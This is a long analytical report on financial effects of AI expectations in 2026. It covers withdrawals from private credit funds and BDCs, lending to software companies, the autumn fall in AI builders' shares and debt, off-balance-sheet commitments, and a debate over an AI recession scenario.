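By this estimate, new demand for withdrawals at Blue Owl's technology fund was no higher than at Blackstone's fund, although its headline figure was almost four times as large. At Blue Owl's larger fund, new demand was below 3%. Mark Goldberg, a former brokerage executive, told Kelly that 3% is the historical average for established funds. Blue Owl said most of the larger fund's requests were old ones, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. If some investors had given up asking, new demand was higher than the table shows. But investors who expect a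 fund to pay only part of each request have a reason to ask for more than they want.

A fund that buys back 5% of its remaining shares each quarter needs about ten quarters to clear a backlog of withdrawal requests for 39% of its shares, and just over two quarters if the requests are for 10%.

In September, 97.9 WEVE reported that analysts at RBC thought withdrawals had probably peaked in the second quarter. *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line* (Kelly, 2026) found that by November, managers hoped withdrawal requests would fall below 5% in the first half of 2027. The Federal Reserve was less optimistic that month. According to 樊, it noted that BDC prices had recently fallen, that the funds were still limiting withdrawals, and that more money was still leaving them than coming in.

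### Where the funds find the cash

Even withdrawals of 5% a quarter are hard to meet for long from a portfolio of loans that rarely trade. *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, 2026) studies funds that let investors leave at the stated value of their shares. Its main figures, as reported in *Semi-liquid private credit funds are facing their first real test* (Powell, 2026), come from 59 BDCs between 2024 and 2026. Cash averaged 5.6% of net assets, enough for about one quarter of withdrawals. Income added 2.8% a quarter, but the funds must pay out at least 90% of it to keep their tax status. Loans due within three months came to less than 0.5%.

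Money from new investors used to cover withdrawals, but new investors tend to stay away when others are leaving. For every 1% of net assets that left a fund, it typically sold illiquid loans worth about 0.9% of net assets and borrowed about another 1.3%. Those amounts add up to more than the money that left, so they show what funds tended to do at such times rather than how they paid for each withdrawal.

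Borrowing to pay investors who leave reduces a fund's ability to absorb losses later. Fitch found that eight of these funds had an average of 85 cents of debt for every dollar of their investors' money at the end of March. In its most severe scenario, with no new investors and no loan repayments for a year, that figure would rise to $1.39, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Fitch says non-traded BDCs can withstand redemptions surge* (2026). Most BDCs cannot take on new debt unless their assets are worth at least 150% of what they owe, a limit of $2 of debt per dollar of investors' money. A fund's loans could lose 31% of their value before it reached that limit if it started with 85 cents of debt per dollar, but only 13% if it started with $1.39. Banks that lend to BDCs often set stricter limits.

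Investors also have a reason to leave if they think a fund overvalues its loans. Suppose a fund has 100 shares that it values at $100 each, but its loans are really worth only $90 a share. If it buys back five shares at $100, the other 95 fall from $90 to about $89.47 each, a loss of about 0.6%. If it buys back 39, the remaining shares fall to about $83.61, a loss of about 7%. The limit on withdrawals prevents most of that larger loss, which supports the argument in *Private Credit Funds Are Working Precisely As Designed To* (2026), an article from ICI, the fund industry's trade association.

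Fang and colleagues argue that a limit on withdrawals doesn't remove the incentive to withdraw before others do. They found that after investors began to worry about software borrowers, in about the second quarter of 2025, quarterly net flows fell more at funds with above-median software exposure than at other funds, by a difference of 2.7% of net assets. The difference was larger at funds that had more debt, paid more to borrow or valued their loans more generously, where withdrawals do the most harm to the investors who remain.

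That fits a run, but there is also a simpler explanation. A software-heavy fund with a lot of debt is riskier, so a careful investor might leave even if nobody else did. Wang's findings complicate both explanations. Software exposure was the strongest predictor of withdrawal requests, yet funds received more requests if they had less debt or if their cash flow covered their dividends. The largest funds also received the most requests, perhaps because more of their money came from individual investors. Fang and colleagues measured money that moved, while Wang measured requests, many of which the funds didn't pay. Even so, if investors had been carefully sorting strong funds from weak ones, the funds with less debt should not have received more requests.

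### New loans become harder to get

A shock to existing loans hurts borrowers only when they need something from their lenders. A private equity firm that can't borrow on the old terms may cancel its purchase of a software company. A company that already has a loan may have to accept higher interest, a shorter term or stricter conditions when it refinances.

KBRA DLD found that lending to smaller SaaS companies dropped sharply in 2025 and was negligible in early 2026. Lenders also became warier of recurring-revenue loans, which they size by subscription income because the borrower doesn't yet make enough profit to support the debt. These loans fell from 51% of SaaS loans in 2023 to 36% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, so lenders began to pull back long before the software sell-off.

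They had good reason to. Recurring-revenue loans paid 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more than other SaaS loans. If a lender recovers 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that premium covers an extra default risk of only 1% to 1.5% a year. The example firm with a 5% yearly chance of ruin from AI would need to pay a far larger premium.

Credit remained generally available. In April, Moody's said that BDCs were finding it harder to sell shares and unsecured debt, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Moody’s downgrades outlook for $400bn BDC sector amid redemption pressures* (2026). But institutions such as pension funds and insurers supply more than 85% of the money in private credit, and Goldman Sachs reported that private credit fundraising recovered in the second quarter. By November, the extra interest, or spread, on high-yield corporate bonds had risen only slightly since the spring,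 and spreads on corporate bonds were still below their long-run median.

The amounts leaving unlisted BDCs are also small next to total lending. In the first quarter, those funds paid out about $2 billion more than they raised. KBRA DLD recorded an average of about $82 billion of new private loans per quarter in 2025. Even if the funds also borrowed a dollar less for each dollar they lost, the shortfall would have been about $4 billion, or 5% of normal lending. Wider credit spreads also attract new lenders, who did not make the old loans and can charge more. Analysts at Wolfe Research expected this to bring money back in 2027.

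### Defaults and the forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Software borrowers have mostly kept paying. At Blue Owl Technology Finance, a listed BDC that lends mainly to technology companies, borrowers' median revenue growth and cash-flow margins had been stable for four quarters. Software loans on non-accrual made up 0.6% of the portfolio at cost and 0.1% at current value. These are loans whose interest the fund has stopped counting as income because it doubts it will be paid. The difference between the two values suggests that the fund expects to recover very little when a software loan fails, perhaps a sixth of its cost.

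Worries about AI eased in the second quarter across the 35 BDCs that KBRA rates, but non-accruals rose again. Alternative Credit Investor's *Fitch Ratings warns of “deteriorating” sector outlook for US BDCs* (2026) reports that Fitch did not expect AI to worsen loan quality much in 2026, although AI could hurt some companies later.

Some investors expect much worse. Bruce Richards, who runs the investment firm Marathon Asset Management, called a default rate of 15% on direct loans to software companies in 2027 and 2028 a "mathematical certainty". He argued that these companies owe eight to ten times their yearly earnings and have almost no cash left after paying interest. The arithmetic is right for companies with that much debt. At an interest rate of 9.5%, a company that owes eight times its earnings before interest and tax spends 76% of those earnings on interest, and one that owes ten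 times spends 95%. But the stable cash flow at Blue Owl's borrowers suggests that many software companies are in better shape.

UBS has modeled a severe AI shock in which defaults across US private credit reach as much as 13%. With recoveries of 40 cents on the dollar, both forecasts imply losses that an average fund could survive:

| Scenario | Loss on all loans | Loss to investors in a fund with 85 cents of debt per dollar of their money |
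|---|---|---|
| 15% of software loans default, software is 20% of the portfolio | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 13% of all loans default | 7.8% | 14.4% |

The second loss would be serious, though interest from the other borrowers would offset part of it. It would also use up more than half of the 13% cushion remaining in a fund that had already borrowed heavily to pay departing investors.

Chernenko and Scharfstein simulated how an even broader shock would affect 104 BDCs, with defaults and credit spreads rising as much as they did in the 2008 financial crisis. The median fund shrank by about 14% of its initial assets within two years, mostly by selling loans. If all BDCs shrank that much, their assets would fall by about $80 billion. Unlisted funds that allow regular withdrawals shrank by 9 to 13 percentage points more than similar funds that don't. When the simulation prevented funds from selling loans,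 about half of the listed funds and about half of the funds that allow withdrawals broke the terms of their bank loans, but the banks still lost nothing if they were willing to wait.

That result fits what happened in 2008 and 2009, when banks waived their limits for two badly damaged BDCs, Allied Capital and American Capital, and got their money back. But waiting helps only if loan values recover, as they do in the simulation, and a borrower that AI has made obsolete will not recover. The simulation also leaves out how one fund's sales lower the price of other funds' loans, so it may understate the effect of many funds selling at once.

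### The case for the lenders

Lenders have several reasons to be calmer than shareholders. Most of these loans are first-lien, which means the lender has first claim on the company's assets. Suppose a software company worth $2 billion owes $800 million and loses 30% of its value. Its owners lose $600 million, but the loan is still only 57% of the company's new value. And if the threat to software doesn't arrive until the mid-2030s, today's lenders may have their money back by then.

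Having the first claim on a borrower's assets may protect lenders less than it seems to, however. Quartz cites an estimate that recoveries on first-lien debt have averaged less than 40 cents on the dollar over the past five years, and that recoveries from software companies should be lower because they have so little physical property to sell. Their main assets are their code and their customers. If AI caused a company to fail, both will have lost value before the lender can take them.

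Short loans protect lenders only if borrowers can refinance when the loans fall due. Most of the loans that Fang and colleagues examined last five to seven years, and less than 2% fall due within a year, so very few borrowers have had to find a new lender since the sell-off began. Blue Owl's managers expect the main test around 2028, when seven-year loans from 2021 fall due. They think strong companies will be able to extend their loans on tighter terms, while weaker ones will have to pay down much of their debt or hand ownership to their lenders.

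### Testing for a reflexive credit crunch

A credit crunch is reflexive only if fear comes before the losses, as it did for software borrowers. Shares and BDC prices fell and investors asked for their money back while most borrowers' revenue held steady.

It is harder to say how much of that fear was about AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Blackstone private credit fund maintains 5% cap as redemption requests remain elevated* (2026) lists lending standards alongside AI as reasons for the withdrawals. Wang found that the median fund's requests had risen every quarter since early 2025, when they were about 0.6% of shares, so withdrawals were growing a year before Anthropic introduced Cowork. The bankruptcies of Tricolor and First Brands in 2025 had nothing to do with AI. Neither did the trouble at Metrics Credit Partners, an Australian manager that froze withdrawals from some funds in 2026 after its auditor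 disputed valuations of assets including commercial property.

The war with Iran can't have started the sell-off, because most of the falls that BIS measured happened before the fighting began at the end of February. The war may have prolonged the withdrawals by raising oil prices and the chance of higher interest rates. Most private loans have a floating rate, so each extra percentage point of interest on an $800 million loan costs the borrower $8 million a year.

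Poor lending in 2021 and 2022 is the hardest cause to separate from AI. Interest rates were very low for most of that period, and private equity firms paid high prices for software companies. Funds with many software loans therefore probably also hold many loans that were too large when they were made. The 5-point gap in BDC returns and the 2.7-point gap in fund flows could both reflect this poor lending as well as fear of AI. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing software borrowers that took on similar debts in the same year but face different threats from AI, such as a maker of accounting systems and a maker of tools for writing advertisements.

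The second condition is that lenders refuse sound borrowers or charge them much more. The evidence for this is partial. In early 2026, small SaaS companies could hardly borrow from direct lenders, and credit spreads widened. But these companies' access to loans had been shrinking since 2025, and nobody has shown that the ones lenders turned away were as healthy as those that got loans earlier. Larger borrowers could still get credit.

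There is no evidence yet for the third condition, that companies have failed that would otherwise have survived. The evidence so far covers only falling share prices, withdrawals, and tighter lending in one part of the market. Low default rates don't rule out later damage, because borrowers can delay default by adding interest to their debt. The loans due in 2028 offer a better test. If healthy software companies with loans due that year fail more often than similar companies with loans due in 2030, scarce credit will probably be the cause.

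## October to December 2026: the fall in the shares and bonds of AI builders

Software shares fell in early 2026 because investors feared that AI's success would hurt software companies. In the autumn, the shares of AI builders fell, mainly because investors doubted that AI would earn enough to repay what companies were spending on it. Investors had priced in both the harm and the gains from AI years ahead, so both groups of shares could fall steeply while sales were still growing.

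Suppose investors see a 50% chance that an AI builder will earn $100 billion in year six, with earnings growing 4% a year after that, and a 50% chance that it will earn nothing. At a discount rate of 9%, the company is worth about $650 billion today. If investors lower the chance of success to 40%, its value falls by a fifth, to $520 billion, five years before anyone can check the forecast.

### From the October peak to the December fall

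AI shares slumped in September after calls to slow AI development, but Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6. By November 20 they had fallen 47.5%. Bomey reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 17.9% over the same period and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value. If it made up about 8% of the S&P 500 at its peak, its fall accounts for nearly 4 of the 11.6 percentage points the index lost.

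Anthropic went public on Thursday, November 19, selling shares at $83 each in the largest share offering ever. The price reached $115.10 soon after trading began at midday. On Friday the shares fell 8.5% to $88.91, which implies a Thursday close of about $97. Investors who bought at the offer price were still up 7%, but those who bought at the high were down 23%.

The Nasdaq fell 5.3% that Friday and Nvidia fell 14%. Mark Hackett, a strategist at the insurer Nationwide, said Anthropic's slide had pulled down other AI shares, but their fall could equally have pulled down Anthropic. An event study can't settle this, because it relies on a record of how a share usually moves with the market, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only one afternoon. If they normally moved 1.6 times as much as the Nasdaq, the market's fall would explain all of Anthropic's.

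The next week the S&P 500 had its largest weekly gain in more than a year (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week*). By December 1 the index was 5.3% below its record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own, so Nvidia had risen about 26% since November 20. The surprise return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a big driver of the recovery, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

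AI shares fell again on December 4, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia and the chip company Broadcom were both down 8.1%, and AMD was down 7.8%, *Newsday* reported. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out computing on them, was down 12%. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day.

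### Separating the causes

Reporters and officials gave at least seven explanations for the fall, and each implies a different pattern of losses:

| Possible cause | Pattern we would expect |
|---|---|
| Doubts about AI profits | All AI builders fall, with or without debt, while other shares hold up |
| Debt and tighter credit | The heaviest borrowers fall most, and their bonds fall too |
| Nvidia's leadership crisis | Nvidia falls, while rivals such as AMD hold up or gain |
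| A US regulator's inquiry into Nvidia's accounting | Nvidia and the customers it finances fall |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Chipmakers fall more than AI developers |
| Local votes against data centers | Companies planning new sites fall, while owners of existing ones may gain |
| Higher interest rates | Shares that depend on distant earnings fall, inside and outside AI |

Several of these events came too late to have started the fall, because AI shares were already falling in mid-October. The elections in which voters backed limits on data centers were in early November, Huang resigned on November 12, and Reuters reported the accounting inquiry on November 20. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* reported that the Nasdaq was down 2.4% in afternoon trading on October 16, and that worries about borrowing had hit CoreWeave and similar companies particularly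 hard.

Interest rates explain the daily moves poorly. On December 1 the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.93% to 5.05%, which should have hurt AI shares, yet Broadcom rose 6.6% and AMD 8.2%. On December 4 both the yield and AI shares fell. But two days of data can't rule out a slower effect. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that rising government bond yields could lower the value of AI companies by raising the discount rate.

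The best evidence that investors doubted AI builders' profits comes from December 4. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, so investors were not simply leaving the stock market. SoftBank's reversal also happened hours before the US government published its weak jobs report, so the OpenAI news is a much more likely cause.

Doubts about profits and worries about debt are harder to separate, because debt magnifies shareholders' losses when a company's assets lose value. CoreWeave's shares could therefore have fallen steeply even if lenders were willing to keep lending to it. Better evidence of worries about debt would be a rise in borrowing costs on days without news about revenue, or larger falls at companies that need new loans soon than at equally indebted companies that can wait.

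November 20 is the hardest day to interpret. Nvidia had just reported strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027, so investors had no reason to expect a sudden drop in sales. If Nvidia's shares normally move 1.8 times as much as the Nasdaq, the index's fall explains about 9.5 percentage points of their 14% loss. The other 4.5 points could be due to the accounting inquiry, uncertainty over who would run the company, or forced selling.

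Forced selling probably made the fall worse. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds had amplified the autumn's price moves by reducing their borrowing, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank had warned in July that borrowing in share markets had increased significantly (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The Federal Reserve found that hedge fund borrowing was at its highest since the data began in 2013 and was concentrated in a few funds (樊).

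The rapid rebound is also consistent with forced selling. Huang's return is another possible explanation, but it can't be the only one, because Broadcom and AMD also recovered, and on December 1 they rose much more than Nvidia.

It is too early to tell whether the lower prices were right, because it is still unclear how much AI builders' customers will pay for AI. OpenAI's shortfall is one of the few direct clues, but it is weak evidence of a failing business, since a fast-growing company can miss an ambitious target. South Korea's exports more than doubled in the year to November, largely because of demand for computer chips, but chip sales only show that AI builders are still spending, which was not in doubt.

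### Debt that does not appear as debt

The largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, are known as hyperscalers. They often sign multi-year leases on new data centers built by developers, who borrow against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until the data center goes into use.

*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana. The fund manager Blue Owl owned 80% of the joint venture that built it, so the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The project's bonds had a high credit rating of A+ but yielded 6.58%. At that rate, borrowing $27 billion costs about $1.8 billion a year in interest.

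Lenders also rely on two other promises that companies make. In a take-or-pay contract, a customer agrees to pay for a certain amount of computing whether or not it uses it. In a residual value guarantee, a company promises that equipment or a building will be worth at least an agreed amount on a later date. Chipmakers often give such guarantees on chips their customers pledge as collateral, according to 樊.

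Suppose a chipmaker guarantees that $100 million of chips will be worth at least $40 million after three years. If demand for computing is strong and the chips sell for $50 million, the chipmaker owes nothing. If demand is weak and they sell for $15 million, it owes $25 million, probably while its new chips are also selling badly.

The European Central Bank (ECB) described leases and similar promises as "debt-like in economic terms". If earnings disappoint, it expects that the full debt behind the AI buildout will gradually appear on the companies' balance sheets and that the companies' credit ratings will worsen. Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup, which in 2007 took $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from investment vehicles it had kept separate. The accounting is similar, but the speed is less so. Citigroup acted to avoid immediate downgrades and forced sales, while a hyperscaler's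 leases begin one building at a time and the company may have years of profits to pay them from.

### How one customer's trouble spreads to its supplier

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. AI companies received about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in exchange.

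The promises exceed the financing by $450 billion, which has to come from other sources, such as the AI companies' own customers or new investors. A hypothetical deal a tenth the size of the IMF's totals can show how a shortfall spreads. A chip supplier invests $30 billion in an AI developer, lenders provide another $65 billion, and the developer promises to buy $140 billion of chips over five years. Assuming it has no other costs, the developer still has to find $45 billion.

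1. The developer's customers pay it only $25 billion, so it can buy only $120 billion of chips. The supplier loses $20 billion of expected revenue, or $4 billion a year.
2. If half of that revenue would have been profit, the supplier earns $2 billion a year less. Investors who value it at 25 times earnings, and who expect the lower sales to last, mark it down by $50 billion.
3. New investors now value the developer at half of what the supplier paid. The supplier's stake loses another $15 billion.
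4. The developer's lenders see that their borrower is weaker and its chips are worth less. They charge more for the next loan or refuse it, and may call on the supplier to honor a guarantee.
5. The supplier itself has $65 billion less market value, so it can raise less money by selling shares or borrowing. It invests less in its other customers, which then order fewer chips.

The loss of value in this example is more than three times the missing revenue, because investors assume that more bad results will follow. The same process raises prices in good times. The ECB noted that circular deals inflate the expected revenue of both sides, since the supplier finances part of the demand it reports. Alphabet and Amazon have also recorded profits from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, a fall in their price could turn those gains into losses.

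But circular financing probably explains only part of the autumn decline. If all 14 deals went as badly as the one in the example, the suppliers would together lose about $650 billion of value, roughly a quarter of what Nvidia alone lost by November 20. Investors must also have become less hopeful about customers that pay with their own money, or have wanted a higher return for holding the shares.

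A supplier with large profits can also survive a bad deal. A company such as CoreWeave, which pays for much of its equipment with debt, is more vulnerable because it needs lenders to keep lending until its data centers earn enough to support it.

### How much AI builders have borrowed

In November 2026 three central banks published estimates of this borrowing. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's figures.

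| Central bank | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | AI-related bonds that hyperscalers will issue in 2026 | Over $305 billion |
| Federal Reserve | All debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October | Over $680 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Unrecorded leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies | Over $3 trillion |
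| ECB | Unrecorded commitments at eight companies | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debts and unrecorded commitments together | Over $4 trillion |

The Federal Reserve found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of new investment-grade debt, the kind that financially strong companies issue, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' share at about 8%. The Federal Reserve's figure is higher partly because it covers many more advanced computing borrowers, and partly because it leaves banks and other financial firms out of the total, while the Bank of England's total includes all investment-grade companies.

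The trillions in commitments also can't be compared directly with ordinary debt, because they are undiscounted totals of payments due over many years and so overstate what the promises are worth today. Adding companies together can also count one data center twice. If Anthropic promises to pay Amazon for computing, and Amazon promises to pay the owner of the building that houses the computers, the total includes both promises. The ECB's eight companies are the Federal Reserve's seven plus Anthropic, which may explain some of the difference between their estimates.

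Even so, the borrowing has grown very quickly. The Federal Reserve thought investment could soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s, though hyperscalers earn far more cash than most telecom companies did and, at least until 2026, had needed less debt. According to the Bank of England, AI companies are borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain, if chipmakers and data center operators are counted. The Bank expected their borrowing needs to grow again in 2027.

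Christine Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote to members of the European Parliament on November 6 that the hyperscalers' large bond sales had raised their borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. If the yield on a ten-year bond they had already sold at 5% rose to 6%, its price would fall from $100 to about $93. That loss would be painful for a cautious investor but much smaller than the losses of Nvidia's shareholders.

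Lagarde reported only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields, but the Bank of England suspected that AI investment was helping to push up real interest rates around the world. Both could be right, because Lagarde was mainly discussing bonds sold in euros, and a worldwide rise in demand for savings could raise all interest rates slowly, without a visible jump when any one company sells bonds.

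### Comparing the debts of AI builders and software companies

| | Software companies | AI builders |
|---|---|---|
| Main lenders | Private credit funds, including BDCs | Bond investors, insurers, banks and private credit funds |
| Amount | About $90 billion to $500 billion, depending on the definition | Over $1.1 trillion of public debt, plus private loans and unrecorded commitments |
| What causes losses | AI succeeds and replaces their products | AI earns less than investors expected |
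| What lenders can take | Mostly code and customer contracts | Chips, buildings and promised rent |

The AI builders owe much more. The best-known of them are also much stronger borrowers, but some of their projects are not. The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private lenders hold the riskier debt of data center developers. Large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centers, private credit funds and related businesses, including utilities. Euro area investors are exposed too, partly through the bonds that technology companies sell in euros, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

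Holding both kinds of loan limits a lender's losses, since AI can't both succeed and disappoint, but it leaves the lender with a loss in either case. Suppose a fund has $50 million in software loans, which lose 20% if AI succeeds, and $50 million in data center loans, which lose 20% if AI disappoints. The fund loses $10 million either way. If it held only software loans, it would lose $20 million if AI succeeded and nothing if AI disappointed.

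But AI could be good enough to replace software and still sell for too little to pay for the data centers. The mixed fund would then lose $20 million. The ECB listed competition from cheaper AI models among the risks to AI companies' valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). A general shortage of credit would also hurt both groups of borrowers.

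Share prices that autumn showed little sign of protection. ServiceNow fell another 20% between October 29 and November 20. If investors had been thinking only about whether AI would replace software, the doubts about AI in those weeks should have helped its shares. Blue Owl is also exposed to both risks, because it invested in Hyperion and runs the technology fund where investors asked to redeem 39% of the shares.

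Private credit can also spread financial trouble from one group of borrowers to the other. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that direct-lending funds have promised some borrowers money on demand. If conditions tighten, those borrowers may all ask for cash while the funds' investors are trying to withdraw their money. A fund might then have to refuse to lend to a sound software company because a data center developer had drawn on its credit line, or the other way round.

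The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that a fall in AI share prices could lead to losses on loans. So far this has not happened on a large scale. When the fall came, the Bank found only limited effects on other markets, even though companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of value in the week of Anthropic's listing. But it cautioned that a more severe shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses on shares.

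### What officials recommend

The IMF wants regulators to limit borrowing by AI companies, private credit funds and other nonbank lenders, and to make sure funds can repay investors who withdraw their money. It suggests requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to these sectors and capping the amount of such lending. If a bank funds a $100 million data center loan with $15 million from its shareholders instead of $10 million, it can lose $5 million more on the loan before its depositors and other creditors are at risk.

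Such rules would protect banks but could push even more of the lending to insurers and funds. The ECB judged in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with other lenders. It called for those lenders to be regulated with the whole financial system in mind. Lagarde's advice was mainly for governments, which can best protect their borrowing costs by keeping their public finances sound. She also wanted closer links between Europe's national capital markets, so that savings could more easily reach companies and governments.

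Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November that staff had begun to model different outcomes for AI, from a boom in growth to a disappointment. In the Fed's survey of financial professionals, the share who named AI as a risk had risen from 50% in the spring to 87% in the autumn, though the survey asked only 23 people. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that sell-offs can be worse when investors don't know where the risk lies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Requiring companies to publish who has guaranteed which debts, and when each lease begins, would address that problem more directly than requiring banks to hold more capital.

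## February to December 2026: can expectations of AI cause a recession?

Falling share prices cause a recession only if households and companies respond by spending less. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by Citrini Research on February 22, 2026, is a detailed story of how AI might bring that about. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. In the story, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

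Citrini labeled the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", but it "gripped Wall Street", according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It may have contributed to the fall in share prices the next day.

### From layoffs to mortgages

The story starts with companies replacing office workers with AI agents in early 2026. Profits rise at first, and companies spend part of the savings on more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Software companies suffer because their customers threaten to write their own programs and, with fewer employees, need fewer licenses. In the essay, ServiceNow responds by cutting 15% of its employees and spending the savings on AI.

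Household spending then weakens. By Citrini's figures, office workers hold half of US jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so losing 2% of office jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. A former product manager who earned $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and many others making similar moves push down wages for existing drivers. People who still have jobs save more because they think they may be next. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

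Software companies start defaulting on their loans that summer. Lenders mark down a $5 billion loan to the customer service company Zendesk to 58 cents on the dollar. Private credit funds ought to be able to wait for a recovery when their investors can't readily withdraw money, but much of that money comes from life insurers. State regulators make the insurers hold more capital against such loans, which forces the insurers to raise money or sell assets in a bad market, and share prices crash in November 2027.

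Mortgages come last. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and many borrowers with excellent credit records now earn less than they did when they took out the loan. Home prices are down 11% in San Francisco. If the mortgage market breaks down too, Citrini expects share prices to fall 57% in total.

### Which events need only fear

| Event in the essay | Must AI replace workers or products first? | How fear alone could contribute |
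|---|---|---|
| Companies lay off office workers | Yes, for lasting cuts | A company with falling shares cuts staff to reassure investors |
| Laid-off workers spend less | Yes | It can't, without layoffs |
| Workers with jobs save more | No | They expect to lose their jobs |
| Software companies default | Mostly | Lenders refuse to refinance sound companies |
| Insurers sell their loans | No | Regulators act on losses they expect |
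| Homeowners miss payments | Yes | Cautious buyers push home prices down |
| Shareholders spend less | No | Share prices fall on expectations |

In an article published eleven days before the essay, Citrini (2026) argued that software shares were so expensive that "the threat of a threat" was enough to bring them down.

If people spend less only because they are afraid, lower interest rates or a few good months can restore their confidence. If AI has actually replaced workers, the fall in spending is harder to reverse. As Citrini points out, even with interest rates at zero, an agent costing $200 a month could still do the $180,000 manager's job.

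### The reply from Citadel Securities

Two days after the essay came out, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It begins with labor market data. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. The share of survey respondents using AI daily for work was stable, which Citadel Securities took as a sign that mass displacement was not imminent.

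That is reasonable evidence about early 2026, but the survey question is a poor measure of displacement. It counts people who use AI, so a company that replaces 50 clerks with agents run by two engineers would add at most two daily users. Low use also doesn't rule out fear of later job losses.

Citadel Securities also argues that the cost of computing will limit displacement. Replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more chips and electricity, which would raise the price of computing until some human workers were cheaper again. This could slow displacement considerably, but by the essay's figures an agent costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so its price could rise 75-fold before it cost as much as the manager. The true gap is probably smaller, because a monthly subscription may not cover the computing that a full-time job would need.

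The most important objection is to what the essay calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but doesn't circulate through the economy. Citadel Securities replies that total output always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, someone must be buying it, so a boom in measured output can't coincide with a collapse in total demand.

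This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a recession. The equation also holds when companies produce less because they can't sell all they could make. The economy in the essay eventually shrinks, so the accounting refutes only the phrase "Ghost GDP" and the early part of the story.

Whether demand falls depends on what happens to the wages that companies no longer pay. In Citrini's example, the company pays employees $30 million less and AI suppliers $15 million more, which leaves $15 million in extra profit. Suppose the laid-off workers find no other income and used to spend 90 cents of every dollar they earned, while the company's owners spend 30 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Household spending changes by:

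−0.90 × 30 + 0.30 × 15 = −22.5 million dollars

If the AI suppliers spend their extra $15 million on data centers, total demand still falls by $7.5 million. If they borrow another $15 million and spend that too, demand rises by $7.5 million. Layoffs could therefore coincide with a boom for as long as AI suppliers invest much more than they earn, but demand would fall when lenders stopped funding the difference.

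Citadel Securities concludes that a sustained slump in demand would require rapid adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labor, no response from governments, little new investment and unlimited growth in computing. These conditions are stricter than a recession requires. Employers cut only about 6% of US payroll jobs in the recession of 2007 to 2009, which was the worst in decades. But Citadel is describing a sustained slump, and governments would probably respond to mass unemployment within a few years.

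Several economists also dismissed the scenario. *The Convergence Problem*, an essay on the episode, reports that Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Noah Smith called the scenario "just a scary story". Both descriptions are fair, though investors knew from the first page that they were reading fiction. They may have sold because the story changed their view of the risks, or because they expected it to frighten others.

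Mike Konczal used models of the whole economy to examine the essay's claims about how AI's gains are distributed. As in the example above, the results of such models depend heavily on the share of their extra income that AI's owners spend or invest. That share is uncertain, so the models are more useful for working out what a slump would require than for estimating how likely one is.

### Why good news can raise demand before it raises output

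If people expect AI to make them richer, they may start spending before it does. Companies may build factories and data centers early to be ready for the demand. The economy can't yet produce more than before, so the immediate result is a boom with rising prices.

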